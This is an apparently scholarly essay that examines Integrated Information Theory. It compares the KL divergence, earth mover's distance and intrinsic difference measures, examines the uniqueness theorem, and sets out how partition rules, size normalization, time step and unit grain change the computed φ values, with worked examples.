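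The table's comparison of IIT 2.0 with IIT 3.0 is harder to dismiss than the others, because IIT 2.0 was the theory's official measure until IIT 3.0 replaced it. The two have a rank correlation of only 0.62 on the same states of the same networks. Adding the minimum over causes and effects, one of the changes made between the two versions, lowered the correlation to 0.47. Proponents of IIT can say that the older formula was wrong, but they then need grounds for thinking the newer one is right other than its resemblance to earlier attempts.

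## Does it matter how the difference between two probability distributions is measured?

IIT 2.0 and IIT 3.0 often give different results for the same network, but several parts of the formula changed between them, so the different results alone don't show which change is responsible. One part that can be isolated is the measure of difference. In every version of the theory, it turns two lists of probabilities, such as those for a system's next state before and after a cut, into one number. Given the same lists, the three official measures can rank two cuts differently by how much damage they do.

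### Three ways to compare two lists

Write $p$ for the probabilities in the intact system and $q$ for those on the other side of the comparison, which are either the probabilities after a cut or the chance level. IIT 2.0 used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Each state $i$ contributes the logarithm of how much more probable it is under $p$ than under $q$, weighted by its probability under $p$. The sum is large when the system rules out many states. It also adds up across independent units, so two units that each contribute 1 bit contribute 2 bits together, and a unit that is equally random under $p$ and $q$ adds nothing.

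IIT 3.0 used the earth mover's distance:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)=\min_T\sum_{x,y}T(x,y)\,d(x,y)$$

$T$ is a plan for turning $p$ into $q$, $T(x,y)$ is the probability it moves from state $x$ to state $y$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between the two states. For on–off units, that distance is the number of units whose states differ. The score is the smallest total, over all plans, of probability moved times distance, so a cut scores highly when it shifts probability to very different states.

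IIT 4.0 uses the intrinsic difference:

$$\mathrm{ID}(p,q)=\max_i\; p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The formula takes only the largest term of the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of adding up all the terms, so a system scores higher when it concentrates its influence on one state.

Balduzzi and Tononi give an example with three AND gates, each of which switches on only if both of the others were on. If the third gate alone is on now, only one of the eight possible earlier states could have led to this, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over those eight is 3 bits. If all three gates are off, four of the eight could have led to this, and the divergence is 1 bit. By hand calculation, the earth mover's distance is 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, and the intrinsic difference is 3 and 0.25. All three measures give the first case the higher value, but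 the ratios are 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 12 to 1 respectively.

In *Mechanism Integrated Information*, Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) explain why IIT's developers abandoned the first two measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was practical and familiar, but the developers had no principled reason to prefer it to any other measure. The earth mover's distance was a first attempt to capture how the parts of an experience relate to one another. It placed two entries in the inventory of causes and effects closer together the more their units and states overlapped. IIT 4.0 lists those relations explicitly, so it no longer needs the distance for that purpose. Barbosa and colleagues also argue that the theory needs a measure uniquely determined by its own requirements, because how conscious a system is cannot depend on which measure someone chooses.

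### The order can reverse

Case A is a single unit. Its next state is certain before a cut, and its two possible states are equally likely after it. Case B has four units and therefore sixteen possible states. Before the cut, four are equally likely and the other twelve are impossible. After the cut, all sixteen are equally likely. The table also includes the L1 distance, which no official version uses. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities.

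| Measure | Case A | Case B | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1 bit | 2 bits | B |
| L1 distance | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Intrinsic difference | 1 ibit | 0.5 ibits | A |

The units differ from row to row, so only the order within a row is meaningful. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how many times the system halves the number of possible states, which is once in case A and twice in case B. The intrinsic difference uses only the best state. In case B that state is four times as likely as chance, which gives 2 bits, but multiplying by its probability of 1/4 reduces the score to half an ibit.

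The earth mover's figure for case B assumes that the four states fix two of the units and leave the other two free. Other sets of four states can give figures from 0.75 to 1.25. The figure can't be lower than 0.75 because three quarters of the probability has to move by at least one unit, so case B always ranks higher on this measure.

Case B is artificial, since some other cut would detach its two purely random units without making any difference, and its φ_s would therefore be zero under any of these measures. But the same reversal can happen in a full calculation. One example compares a loop of two units that copy each other correctly 90 per cent of the time with a separate loop of four units in which each copies the one before it correctly 92 per cent of the time. IIT 4.0's rules for cuts, size and ties stay fixed, and only the measure changes. By hand calculation, the minimum partition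 severs two of the copying lines in each loop under all three official measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence then gives 1.06 bits for the loop of two and 1.20 for the loop of four, and the earth mover's distance gives 0.80 and 0.84. Only the intrinsic difference makes the smaller loop the more integrated one, at 1.37 against 1.26.

Exclusion doesn't require a choice between these loops, because they share no units, but it relies on the same kind of comparison when candidates overlap.

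### Two missing yardsticks

While IIT 3.0 was the official version, Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, objected that nothing in the theory fixed the choice of measure. Their standard is strict, but it comes from IIT's own claims. If the quantity of consciousness is identical to the value of a formula, no rival formula should be consistent with the axioms, and the formula should always give a definite answer. A measure that merely correlates with consciousness wouldn't have to meet that standard.

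They identified two gaps. One concerns the distance between states, which must be defined before the earth mover's distance can be calculated. Counting the units that differ works for on–off units, but units with more than two states allow several other distances. One could add up the unit-by-unit differences, take the square root of the sum of their squares, or use only the largest difference. Nothing about the system itself determines which to use. The choice matters even for on–off units once two or more of them change. With these three distances, the earth mover's score for case B is 1, 0.85 and 0.75 respectively.

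Units with three states raise a further difficulty, because the earth mover's score depends on how far apart the states are taken to be. Suppose that a unit with states numbered 0, 1 and 2 is certain to be in state 0 before a cut and equally likely to be in any of the three afterwards. If the distance between two states is the difference between their numbers, the score is 1. If all three states are one unit of distance apart, it is 2/3. With the first measure of distance, renumbering the states so that the certain one is in the middle also lowers the score to 2/3, although nothing physical has changed.

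This half of the objection no longer applies. The intrinsic difference compares the probability of a state with the probability of the same state after the cut or by chance, so it doesn't depend on how far apart two states are, and renaming the states doesn't change it.

The other gap concerns the choice of distance between probability distributions, for which there are many candidates (Tegmark listed seven). Replacing the earth mover's distance with the intrinsic difference doesn't close this gap, because the intrinsic difference is one more candidate. But Barrett and Mediano called Φ undefined only "in the absence of a well-argued principle" for choosing one measure, and IIT's developers have since offered a theorem as that principle.

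### The uniqueness theorem

The theorem comes from *A measure for intrinsic information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2020), which introduces it with a thought experiment. A person sits in a sealed room, reads symbols on a screen and passes them on with a keyboard. The person can't contact the sender, inspect the wires or agree on a code for correcting errors. The first room has one reliable wire, so the screen shows one of two symbols. The second has eight reliable wires and 256 possible symbols. The third also has eight wires, but seven of them carry only noise.

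The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives these three rooms 1, 8 and 1 bits. The third room scores the same as the first because an engineer with access to both ends could still recover the signal on the one good wire. But the person inside sees only whole symbols, which are correct one time in 128. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that the third room is far worse than the first from the inside, and the intrinsic difference reflects this by giving it 1/128 of an ibit.

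They then state three properties that a measure $D(p,q)$ should have if it is to describe information from the inside:

- *Causality*: $D(p,q)$ is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical, and only then.
- *Specificity*: the score belongs to a single state. Some function $f$ gives each state a value based on its two probabilities, and $D$ is the largest of these values, $\max_i f(p_i,q_i)$.
- *Intrinsicality*: combining two independent noiseless sources adds their scores (expansion), and adding an independent source of pure noise with $m$ equally likely states divides the score by $m$ (dilution).

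According to the theorem, the only measure with all three properties is

$$D(p,q)=k\,\max_i\; p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $k$ is a positive constant that only sets the unit of measurement. With $k=1$ and base-2 logarithms, this is the intrinsic difference. The theorem covers only the measure, and not the choice of cuts, normalization or rules for ties, which need reasons of their own.

### Dilution does most of the work

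A short derivation shows what each property contributes. Specificity reduces the problem to finding the function $f$. Two certain states with chance levels $q_1$ and $q_2$ combine into one certain state with chance level $q_1q_2$, so expansion requires

$$f(1,q_1q_2)=f(1,q_1)+f(1,q_2)$$

The logarithm is the well-behaved function that turns products into sums, which gives $f(1,q)=-k\log q$. Adding $m$ equally likely noise states divides both $p$ and $q$ by $m$, so dilution requires

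$$f\!\left(\frac{p}{m},\frac{q}{m}\right)=\frac{f(p,q)}{m}$$

If this scaling holds for every factor, then $f(p,q)=p\,f(1,q/p)=k\,p\log(p/q)$. Expansion therefore supplies the logarithm, and dilution supplies the probability in front of it. (A full proof has to handle the details of extending both rules to all probabilities.)

The probability in front also reverses the order of cases A and B. If noise diluted the score at a different rate, dividing it by some other power of $m$, the same derivation would give a different measure that still satisfies causality, specificity and expansion.

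| Noise with $m$ states divides the score by | Resulting measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | $\max_i \log_2(p_i/q_i)$ | 1 | 2 |
| $\sqrt{m}$ | $\max_i \sqrt{p_i}\,\log_2(p_i/q_i)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $m$ | $\max_i p_i\log_2(p_i/q_i)$ | 1 | 0.5 |

The measure in the top row is one of the Rényi divergences. Case B ranks first if the power of $m$ is below one half, and case A ranks first if it is above. Barbosa and colleagues first describe their property in words, saying that information should decrease when a channel grows without gaining signal. Every positive power fits that description, and the measure is unique only because their formal version fixes the power at one.

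In their 2021 paper, Barbosa and colleagues concede that the factor may look "somewhat arbitrary". They reply that once information has to belong to one state, adding $n$ equally likely noise states must divide the causal power over that state by $n$. Adding those states divides both the state's probability and its chance level by $n$, so the state is still exactly as many times more likely than chance as before. Causal power is divided by $n$ only if it is proportional to probability, which is the assumption the factor was supposed to rest on.

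The sealed room gives the factor some independent support. If wrong symbols count for nothing, multiplying the probability of a correct symbol by the information in it gives the average amount of correct information the person relays, so it is natural to divide by $m$. But this depends on counting only whole symbols. Someone in the third room who copies every symbol exactly as it appears passes on the good wire's signal every time, without knowing which wire is good. If correct signals were counted wire by wire, the third room would not rank below the first.

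Dilution also helps the theory give causes and effects definite borders. In one of the 2021 examples, unit A completely determines the next state of B and barely influences that of D. In base-2 units, A's effect on B alone scores 1 on both measures. Including D lowers the intrinsic difference to 0.63, so a search for the maximum leaves D out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would rise slightly, to 1.01, so D would become part of the effect. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) presents this as a basic contrast between the two kinds of information. Shannon information, which includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, never decreases as units are added, whereas integrated information is highest for a definite set of units that is often not the largest.

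This justifies some penalty on noise, but not this particular one, because including D would also lower the score with the square-root penalty, to 0.84. But the size of the penalty does affect where the border falls. Barbosa and colleagues consider channels in which each wire is correct 88 per cent of the time, and find that the intrinsic difference is highest with eight wires. With the square-root penalty, the score would be highest with sixteen.

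Someone could accept IIT's axioms and still reject the theorem's premises. The axiom behind intrinsicality is that an experience exists for whoever has it. It seems reasonable to infer that the measure should depend only on the system's own units, connections and present state. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence also meets that condition, since it uses the same probabilities as the intrinsic difference. Barbosa and colleagues object that it describes what an outside designer could extract with error-correcting codes. Engineers do interpret the number that way, but calculating it doesn't require a designer. Deriving dilution from the axiom requires a further premise, that a system must take each of its states whole, and deriving the exact factor requires another.

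Specificity is also open to dispute, although the 2021 paper calls the maximum over states uncontroversial. Balduzzi and Tononi argued that seeing pure darkness is informative because it rules out an enormous number of other experiences, and they used a measure that depends on the whole distribution. An experience can be specific even if the information in it depends on all the alternatives. The theorem narrows the debate considerably, because anyone who prefers another measure now has to say which of the three properties they give up, but it doesn't show that the axioms leave only one choice.

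### How the formula changed after the theorem

The developers have changed the formula several times since 2020. In 2021, Barbosa and colleagues applied the measure to the causes and effects of parts of a system. They changed specificity so that the score is the largest absolute value, and proved a matching theorem. They reasoned that a message is informative only if it makes the right answer more likely, but a mechanism has an effect whether it raises or lowers a state's probability. In one of their examples, the selected effect is a state that the mechanism makes less likely than chance, because that state is still more probable than any other.

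IIT 4.0 uses the measure in two steps, and the theorem covers only the first well. The first step selects an effect and a cause by comparing the system with chance. The effect side uses exactly the 2020 formula. Albantakis and colleagues are more cautious about the cause side than they need to be at this step. With all earlier states equally likely, Bayes' rule makes $p_c(s\mid \bar s)/p_c(s)$ equal to the probability of the cause given the present state, divided by that cause's chance level, so the cause-side score is also an intrinsic difference. This equality generally fails once a cut changes the overall probability of the present state.

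The second step measures what a cut does. IIT 4.0 keeps the state it has already selected, instead of finding the state with the largest value across the cut, and counts any increase in that state's probability as zero. Suppose a unit has one excitatory and one inhibitory input, both on, and will switch on with probability 0.6. Cutting the inhibitory input raises this to 0.8. If "on" is the selected state and nothing else changes, IIT 4.0 gives the cut a value of zero on the effect side. But the intrinsic difference between the two distributions is 0.4 ibits, because the probability of "off" falls from 0.4 to 0.2. IIT 4.0's value for a cut therefore lacks the causality property, since it can be zero when the two distributions differ.

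A defender could reply that the theorem fixes the function $f$ and that other principles of the theory determine which state to apply it to. That is a coherent way to build a measure, but the measure is then unique only if those other principles determine a single state.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, made a larger change. They consider a unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can set it to on or off and see what happens, but left to itself a unit that is on has no alternative to staying on. Mayner and colleagues conclude that it can't make a difference to itself. Their revised formula therefore also requires a system to have alternatives, which they measure by "intrinsic differentiation":

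$$\mathrm{idiff}_e=-\log_2 p_e(s'_e\mid s)$$

Causes have a corresponding term. Intrinsic information becomes the lesser of this new quantity and the old one, again taking the lower of the cause and effect values, and φ_s can't exceed it. A fully deterministic system now has a φ_s of zero at the scale where it is deterministic. Mayner and colleagues add that the same system may still have alternatives at a coarser scale, where many detailed states count as one. For a single unit that stays in its present state with probability $p$, φ_s peaks at 0.427 when $p$ is 0.744.

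The new formula also reverses the earlier comparisons. The pair of units that copy each other perfectly drops from 2 ibits to 0, while the pair that copies correctly nine times in ten drops from 1.37 to 0.30 and now scores higher. The loop of four units scores 0.48, again more than the loop of two. If the same limit applies to the effects in cases A and B, case A falls to 0 and case B stays at 0.5, so case B ranks higher, as it did under the measures that IIT had abandoned.

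Intrinsic differentiation is an intrinsic difference between certainty and the system's actual probabilities, so the 2020 measure still appears in the formula. But the theorem doesn't justify making that comparison or taking the lesser of two scores. The combined quantity also lacks the causality property, because a deterministic system scores zero even when its next state is as far from chance as possible. The room with eight reliable wires, which was clearly the best under the 2020 measure, would also score zero, because each symbol leaves no doubt about what the sender sent.

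An October 2026 preprint, *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, already uses the revised formula. The revision can also change which description of a system has the highest φ_s. In an earlier example by IIT's developers, a pair of noisy AND gates had a higher φ_s when treated as one large unit than as two small ones. When Mayner and colleagues recalculated the example with the new formula, the two small units had the higher φ_s at the original noise level.

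## Does it matter which cuts are allowed and how cuts of unequal size are compared?

Any measure of difference gives one number for each cut. The system's score then depends on which cuts the theory compares and how it compares cuts that sever few connections with cuts that sever many. IIT's developers have changed both rules between versions, and the practical variants use still other rules.

### Which cuts to compare

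Tegmark describes a system of four units in which units 1 and 3 swap states at every step, as do units 2 and 4. Separating units 1 and 2 from units 3 and 4 breaks all four connections and loses 4 ibits by the IIT 4.0 formula, while separating the two pairs from each other breaks no connections and loses 0. The minimum is therefore 0, which is correct because the pairs are independent, but a search finds it only if it includes the cut between them.

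According to Mediano and colleagues, the decoder-based measure, the geometric measure and causal density, as originally defined, separate every unit from every other and don't search for a minimum. In Tegmark's system of two unconnected pairs, that cut loses 4 ibits by the IIT 4.0 formula, so the pairs would look like one integrated system.

Another scheme allows only cuts into two equal halves. It gives the right answer for two copying pairs but not for three. With three pairs, each half contains three units, so every permitted cut splits at least one pair and loses at least 2 ibits. Mediano and colleagues used equal halves in their simulations but did not propose them as the correct definition.

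All the official versions allow uneven cuts, and IIT 2.0 and IIT 4.0 also allow cuts into more than two parts. Allowing more parts would make little difference if the cut with the smallest loss were always selected, because dividing a part again severs more connections and usually increases the loss. Marshall and colleagues explain that it can matter in IIT 4.0, where a cut into many parts can be selected if the loss grows more slowly than the size of the cut.

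### Why the size of a cut needs a correction

A small part can share only a little information with the rest of the system, so cutting it off loses little even when the part is tightly connected. Tegmark concludes that taking the plain minimum over all cuts makes no sense. *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) reports that, without a correction for size, the cut that minimizes the geometric measure often separates one unit from all the others.

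Albantakis and colleagues describe the kind of system that a correction should handle, in which a bridge of a few units joins two large groups. Suppose each group has ten units, four lines run from the first group to the second, and cutting a line loses 1 ibit. The least connected unit sends out only two lines, so cutting them loses 2 ibits, while cutting the bridge in one direction loses 4. The uncorrected minimum therefore falls on the single unit and misses the obvious weak point between the groups. However, the single unit could have sent lines to 19 others, and the first group could have sent 100 lines to the second. The loss per possible connection is 0.105 ibits for the single unit and 0.04 for the bridge, so the corrected minimum falls on the bridge.

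Balduzzi and Tononi had the same aim in 2008 but used a different factor. They divided the loss by

$$K=(r-1)\,\min_k H(M^k)$$

where $r$ is the number of parts and $H(M^k)$ is the entropy of part $k$. If all states of a set of on–off units are equally likely, the entropy in bits is simply the number of units, so $K$ is the size of the smallest part times the number of other parts.

Marshall and colleagues prove that the IIT 4.0 factor is the largest loss a cut could cause. If a unit loses $m$ on–off inputs, the cut replaces its original probability with an average over $2^m$ input patterns. One of those patterns is the real one, so the average can't fall below the original probability divided by $2^m$, and the loss can't exceed $m$ ibits. Summing these limits over all units that lose inputs gives the number of connections the cut could sever.

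For seven units, the two factors compare as follows. (The IIT 4.0 figures for the first two cuts are for severing connections in one direction.)

| Cut | IIT 2.0 factor | IIT 4.0 factor |
|---|---|---|
| One unit from the other six | 1 | 6 |
| Three units from the other four | 3 | 12 |
| All seven units from one another | 6 | 42 |

The factor that divides the loss is three times as large for the more even cut as for the single-unit cut in IIT 2.0, but only twice as large in IIT 4.0. If cutting off the single unit loses 0.50 and separating three units from four loses 1.20, the IIT 2.0 scores are 0.50 and 0.40. The more even cut has the lower score, so it is selected and the reported value is 1.20. For the same losses, the IIT 4.0 scores are 0.083 and 0.100, so the single-unit cut is selected and the reported value is 0.50.

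Discussing the IIT 2.0 normalization factor in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, Oizumi and colleagues doubted in 2016 that any theoretical foundation could decide which normalization is best, and questioned whether the factor suits continuous data. The problem with continuous data is serious, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of measurement. For a voltage that follows a bell curve, the entropy is zero when the standard deviation is about 0.24 in the chosen unit, and negative below that. Switching from millivolts to microvolts adds about 10 bits to the entropy of every channel. The factor can therefore be zero or negative, and the choice of unit can change which cut is selected. Mediano and colleagues list both of Barrett and Seth's practical measures among those defined with this factor.

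The IIT 4.0 factor doesn't have this problem, since it only counts connections. Albantakis and colleagues argue that it makes the comparison fair, because the score then reflects how strongly the parts interact rather than their number or size. This is a good reason to use some factor, but not theirs in particular, since the IIT 2.0 factor also finds the bridge between the two groups of ten. The newer factor has the advantage that it follows from the formula for the loss, so nobody has to choose it separately.

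That still depends on which systems the maximum covers. To reach the maximum, every unit that loses inputs must respond to exactly one pattern of them. A unit that copies one neighbour can never lose more than 1 ibit, no matter how many other units could have been connected to it. If the maximum were instead taken over systems with the same wiring, the count in the bridge example would be four lines for the bridge and two for the single unit. Both would score 1 ibit per line, and the bridge would no longer stand out. Counting connections that don't exist is therefore reasonable if the aim is to find places where a system is thinly connected. The axiom that experience is a single whole doesn't determine whether the weakest link is the one with the smallest loss or the smallest loss for its size.

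Mayner and colleagues keep the same factor in their revised formula and still describe it as the largest possible integrated information for the cut. But it is no longer the largest possible φ_s, because a system reaches that limit only if its next state is certain, and the revised formula gives such a system a φ_s of zero.

### Choosing by one number and reporting another

Because IIT 2.0 and IIT 4.0 use the factor only to choose the cut, the reported value can jump. For example, a system of seven units might have a cut A that severs 6 possible connections and loses 0.50, and a cut B that severs 12 and loses 0.98. If a cut's size is the number of connections it severs divided by six, and its score is its loss divided by its size, A scores 0.50/1 = 0.50 and B scores 0.98/2 = 0.49. If no other cut scores lower, B is the minimum partition and φ_s is 0.98.

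If the system is now strengthened slightly so that B loses 1.02 and A still loses 0.50, B's score rises to 0.51 and A becomes the minimum partition. φ_s then falls by almost half, to 0.50, even though B loses more than before and A loses the same amount.

The jump comes from choosing a cut by its score but reporting its loss. If every cut's loss changes smoothly, the smallest loss and the smallest score each change without jumps. But when two cuts swap places as the lowest-scoring cut, their scores are equal, so the ratio of their losses equals the ratio of their sizes. In a system of $n$ units, sizes range from $n-1$ to $n(n-1)$, so φ_s could in principle change by a factor of $n$.

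The same thing happens in a full calculation on a system very close to one that Marshall and colleagues published. Their system has four noisy units in a ring, all off. Each unit receives input with a weight of 0.4 from the unit before it, 0.3 from the unit after it, 0.2 from itself and 0.1 from the unit opposite. They report a φ_s of 0.3393 and a minimum partition that separates two neighbouring units from the other two in both directions.

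Suppose that each unit's connection to itself becomes slightly weaker and its connection to the opposite unit becomes stronger by the same amount. The table shows the effect under several rules. (The figures are hand calculations that use the IIT 4.0 measure of difference throughout; the first one matches the published value.)

| Rule for choosing the cut | Opposite weight 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
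| IIT 4.0 | 0.339 | 0.349 | 0.133 |
| IIT 4.0 cuts, no size factor | 0.131 | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| Two-way cuts into two parts, no size factor | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.344 |
| Two-way cuts into equal halves | 0.339 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| Two-way cuts into any number of parts, IIT 2.0 factor | 0.339 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| Every unit separated | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.844 |

The integrated information rises steadily under every rule except the official one, under which it falls by more than 60 per cent between the last two columns. At a weight of 0.11, separating the neighbouring pairs loses 0.0436 per possible connection, and severing the outputs of one unit loses 0.0440. At 0.12 both losses are higher, at 0.0449 and 0.0443, but the second is now the smaller, so the minimum partition switches from a cut that severs eight possible connections to one that severs three.

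Part of this fall depends on the symmetry of the ring. Severing two parts in both directions loses the sum of the two one-way losses and has twice the size, so its score is the average of the two one-way scores. It can therefore tie with the one-way cuts but can't score lower than both. In the published system all three scores are equal, and IIT 4.0 breaks the tie by choosing the cut with the largest loss, which gives a φ_s of 0.339. If influence in one direction were even slightly weaker, the cut in that direction would have the lowest score and φ_s would be about 0.17. The fall would then be from about 0.17 to 0.13, which is still a jump but a much smaller one.

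The revision by Mayner and colleagues doesn't remove the problem either. It requires a system to have alternatives, which caps φ_s at 0.280 in all three columns, so the values become 0.280, 0.280 and 0.133.

In this example the jump doesn't change which units are conscious. If the outside units are held off, no smaller set within the ring scores above about 0.06, so all four units remain the complex. Φ, the amount of consciousness, doesn't depend on the system's minimum partition in IIT 4.0, so it wouldn't jump either. But if the ring belonged to a larger network and an overlapping set scored 0.25, the four units would outscore that set at a weight of 0.11 but not at 0.12. A tiny change in the connections would then move the border of the conscious system.

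Reporting the score instead of the loss would prevent such jumps, but it would make large systems look very weakly integrated. Two units that copy each other perfectly would score 1, and a ring of four perfect copiers would score 0.25, although both have a φ_s of 2 ibits under the present rule. Exclusion would then favour small sets of units. Dropping the factor would also prevent the jumps, but the cut with the smallest loss would again tend to be one that separates a single unit from the rest.

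### What a faster search changes

The number of possible cuts grows so fast that researchers often search only some of them. A system of $n$ units can be divided into two parts in $2^{n-1}-1$ ways, or $2^n-2$ if each one-way cut counts separately. The number of ways to divide it into any number of parts is the Bell number, which grows much faster. The table leaves out the undivided system, and its last row counts cuts that sever the same connections as a single cut.

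| Permitted cuts | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal halves | 3 | 35 | 6,435 |
| Any two parts, two-way | 7 | 127 | 32,767 |
| Any two parts, one-way | 14 | 254 | 65,534 |
| Any number of parts, two-way | 14 | 4,139 | about 10.5 billion |
| IIT 4.0 | 150 | 510,313 | about 54 trillion |

Tegmark points out that allowing only equal halves saves little computation, because most ways of dividing a large system in two are close to even. He proposed a faster method for systems with continuous values. It ignores all connections below a threshold strength, raises the threshold until the largest group of units still connected contains about half the system, and uses that group as one side of the cut. He tested it on 7,000 simulated systems of 16 variables, considering only equal halves. When the most damaging cut lost more than twice as much as the least damaging one, the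 method found the exact minimum 95 per cent of the time. When the cuts were harder to tell apart, it overestimated the value by up to 15 per cent in the median case.

If a shortcut keeps the definition and tries to find the same minimum, its errors are ordinary approximation errors. Other shortcuts change the definition. *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* concludes that Queyranne's algorithm, a fast way to search for a minimum, is a valid option only for researchers who want the minimum without normalization. Someone who adopts it for speed therefore also gives up normalizing for the size of the parts, and often gets cuts that separate one unit from the rest.

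The "cut one" shortcut, which tries only single-unit cuts, raises the same difficulty. Nilsen and colleagues found that it agreed almost perfectly with the full calculation, but they tested it on IIT 3.0, which has no size factor, so the true minimum probably often fell on a single unit anyway. Albantakis and colleagues still mention "cut one" as a possible simplification for IIT 4.0, although they introduced the size factor partly so that the minimum would not default to single units. Without a size factor, an incomplete search can only overestimate integrated information, but in IIT 4.0 it can also produce an underestimate, because the cut with the lowest score need not be the one with the smallest loss. In the four-unit ring with an opposite weight of 0.11, for example, "cut one" gives 0.132 instead of 0.349.

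## What changes with the time step, the states and the scale of description?

The calculations so far have all started from a model whose units, states and time step were already chosen. The same physical system can be modelled in many ways, and its integrated information can be high in one model and zero in another.

### One pair of units at four speeds

In the noisy pair from earlier, A and B copy each other, and each copy is correct nine times in ten. Over one step, A's next state depends only on B and B's only on A, so cutting the connections between them destroys information. Over two steps, each unit's state is copied to the other and back, so each unit depends only on its own earlier state. At that time step there are no connections between A and B to cut, and the pair's φ_s is zero.

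Over two steps, the system behaves as two separate units that each tend to keep their own state. A's state matches its state two steps earlier if both copies are right (probability 0.81) or both are wrong (0.01), which gives a total probability of 0.82. The table gives the values of φ_s, calculated by hand with the 2023 formula.

| Length of a step in the model | A and B together | Each unit alone |
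|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.35 |

Someone who recorded this pair at every second step would find its two members independent, even if the data contained no errors. The practical variants behave the same way. The whole-minus-sum measure, for example, gives the pair 1.06 bits over one step and exactly 0 over two.

For these variants the researcher chooses the interval, which Mediano and colleagues write as a free parameter, τ. For example, *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) tracked integrated information in living networks of neurons as they learned, using a measure whose value depends on how coarsely one divides time. The interval can also affect which of two systems scores higher. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) studies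 pairs of random walkers with a force that pulls them back, and the whole-minus-sum measure ranks these systems differently at different intervals.

*Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) compared integrated information across scales of space and time. In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues made this comparison part of the theory, so the researcher doesn't choose the interval and the grain that counts is the one with the highest φ_s. Exclusion then applies across grains as well as across sets of units. In the noisy pair, the two units together over one step score 1.37, which is higher than 0.59, so by this rule there is one conscious system and not two.

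The choice of formula can change which time step gives the higher score. Under the revision by Mayner and colleagues, which requires a system to have alternatives, the pair over one step still scores slightly higher than each unit over two steps, at 0.30 against 0.29. But the order reverses for a single unit that keeps its own state nine times in ten. Under the 2023 formula, this unit scores 0.76 over one step and 0.59 over two, because noise builds up with time. Under the revised formula, it scores 0.15 over one step and 0.29 over two, because the extra noise gives it more alternatives.

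### What may count as a larger unit

A search over all grains needs restrictions, because otherwise a modeller could group unrelated units, choose a clever rule for when the group counts as "on", and get a high score from the rule. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out what IIT now allows. It starts from micro units, the finest units that anyone could manipulate and observe, and builds larger ones from them. A larger unit has a set of constituents, a number of micro updates over which its state is read, and a mapping that assigns every possible sequence of constituent states to "on" or "off". It may also have some background units to itself, which can carry its influence but don't belong to the conscious system.

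A larger unit has to meet these conditions:

- It has exactly two states.
- Its constituents, taken as a system, have a φ_s above zero.
- They also have a higher φ_s than any other permissible system that could be built from the same constituents and background without using longer updates. Marshall and colleagues call this being "maximally irreducible within".
- It shares no constituents or background with another unit of the same system, and nothing that is a constituent of one can serve as background for another.

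A complex must score higher than any system that extends beyond it, but a larger unit need not. If it had to, no complex could have larger units as its parts. Units of different grains can also belong to the same complex.

The two-state rule is the most surprising, because a group of neurons seems to have many levels of activity. Marshall and colleagues argue that a unit with three or more states would need internal machinery to tell them apart. A cut between large units can't reach that machinery, so the machinery's effects would be credited to the wrong level. The rule also excludes models that PyPhi, the theory's software, can already handle, since *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* extended it to units with any finite number of states. Marshall and colleagues say such models can still be useful to an experimenter but don't describe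 the system as it is for itself.

A test case shows the purpose of the integration conditions. Four noisy units each take input mainly from their horizontal neighbour, and each has a φ_s of 0.024 on its own. If vertical neighbours have no connection, a vertical pair scores zero and can't be a unit. With a very weak connection the pair scores 0.005, which is still too low because one member alone scores higher. The pair qualifies as a unit only if the connection is strong. The previous version of the framework, from 2018, had no such requirement for units. It tested only the whole system, using micro-level cuts that often split the larger units.

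These conditions also remove the two-step entries in the table for the copying pair. A has no effect on itself within a single update, so its φ_s as a single-unit system is zero and it can't be lengthened into a unit that covers two updates. The pair is therefore selected without comparing scores.

Allowing larger units can greatly raise φ_s. In one example by Marshall and colleagues, no set of the four micro units scores above 0.044, but grouping them into two pairs gives a system that scores 1.004. In another, eight micro units reach at most 0.135, but two groups of four, each read over two updates through one output unit, reach 1.118. In both cases the large units copy each other fairly reliably even though the small ones are noisy or weakly bound together, and φ_s increases with reliability.

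Neither example shows which grain is best, because there are too many possible mappings to test. Two constituents have 14 mappings over one update and 65,534 over two, and four constituents have about 10⁷⁷ over two. Marshall and colleagues tried all 14 in their smallest example. In the larger ones they tested a promising mapping, and they claim only that some larger grain beats the smallest. Finding out whether a larger-scale description of a computer outscores a description of its transistors would require the same search.

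The rule has consequences that experimenters could in principle look for. If the brain's units were minicolumns (small columns of neurons in the cortex), Marshall and colleagues think an update might last around 30 milliseconds. A change in the rate or timing of neuronal firing would then alter experience only if it switched some minicolumn from one of its two states to the other.

### Equally likely according to which list?

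IIT's chance level gives every state equal weight, whereas the practical variants use observed frequencies. The difference is easiest to see in the smallest example in *Intrinsic units*, a pair of noisy AND gates that Mayner and colleagues later recalculated. Each gate is 95 per cent likely to switch on if both gates are on, and 5 or 6 per cent likely otherwise. With both gates off, the pair scores 0.005 when treated as two units and 0.788 when treated as one large unit that is on when both gates are on.

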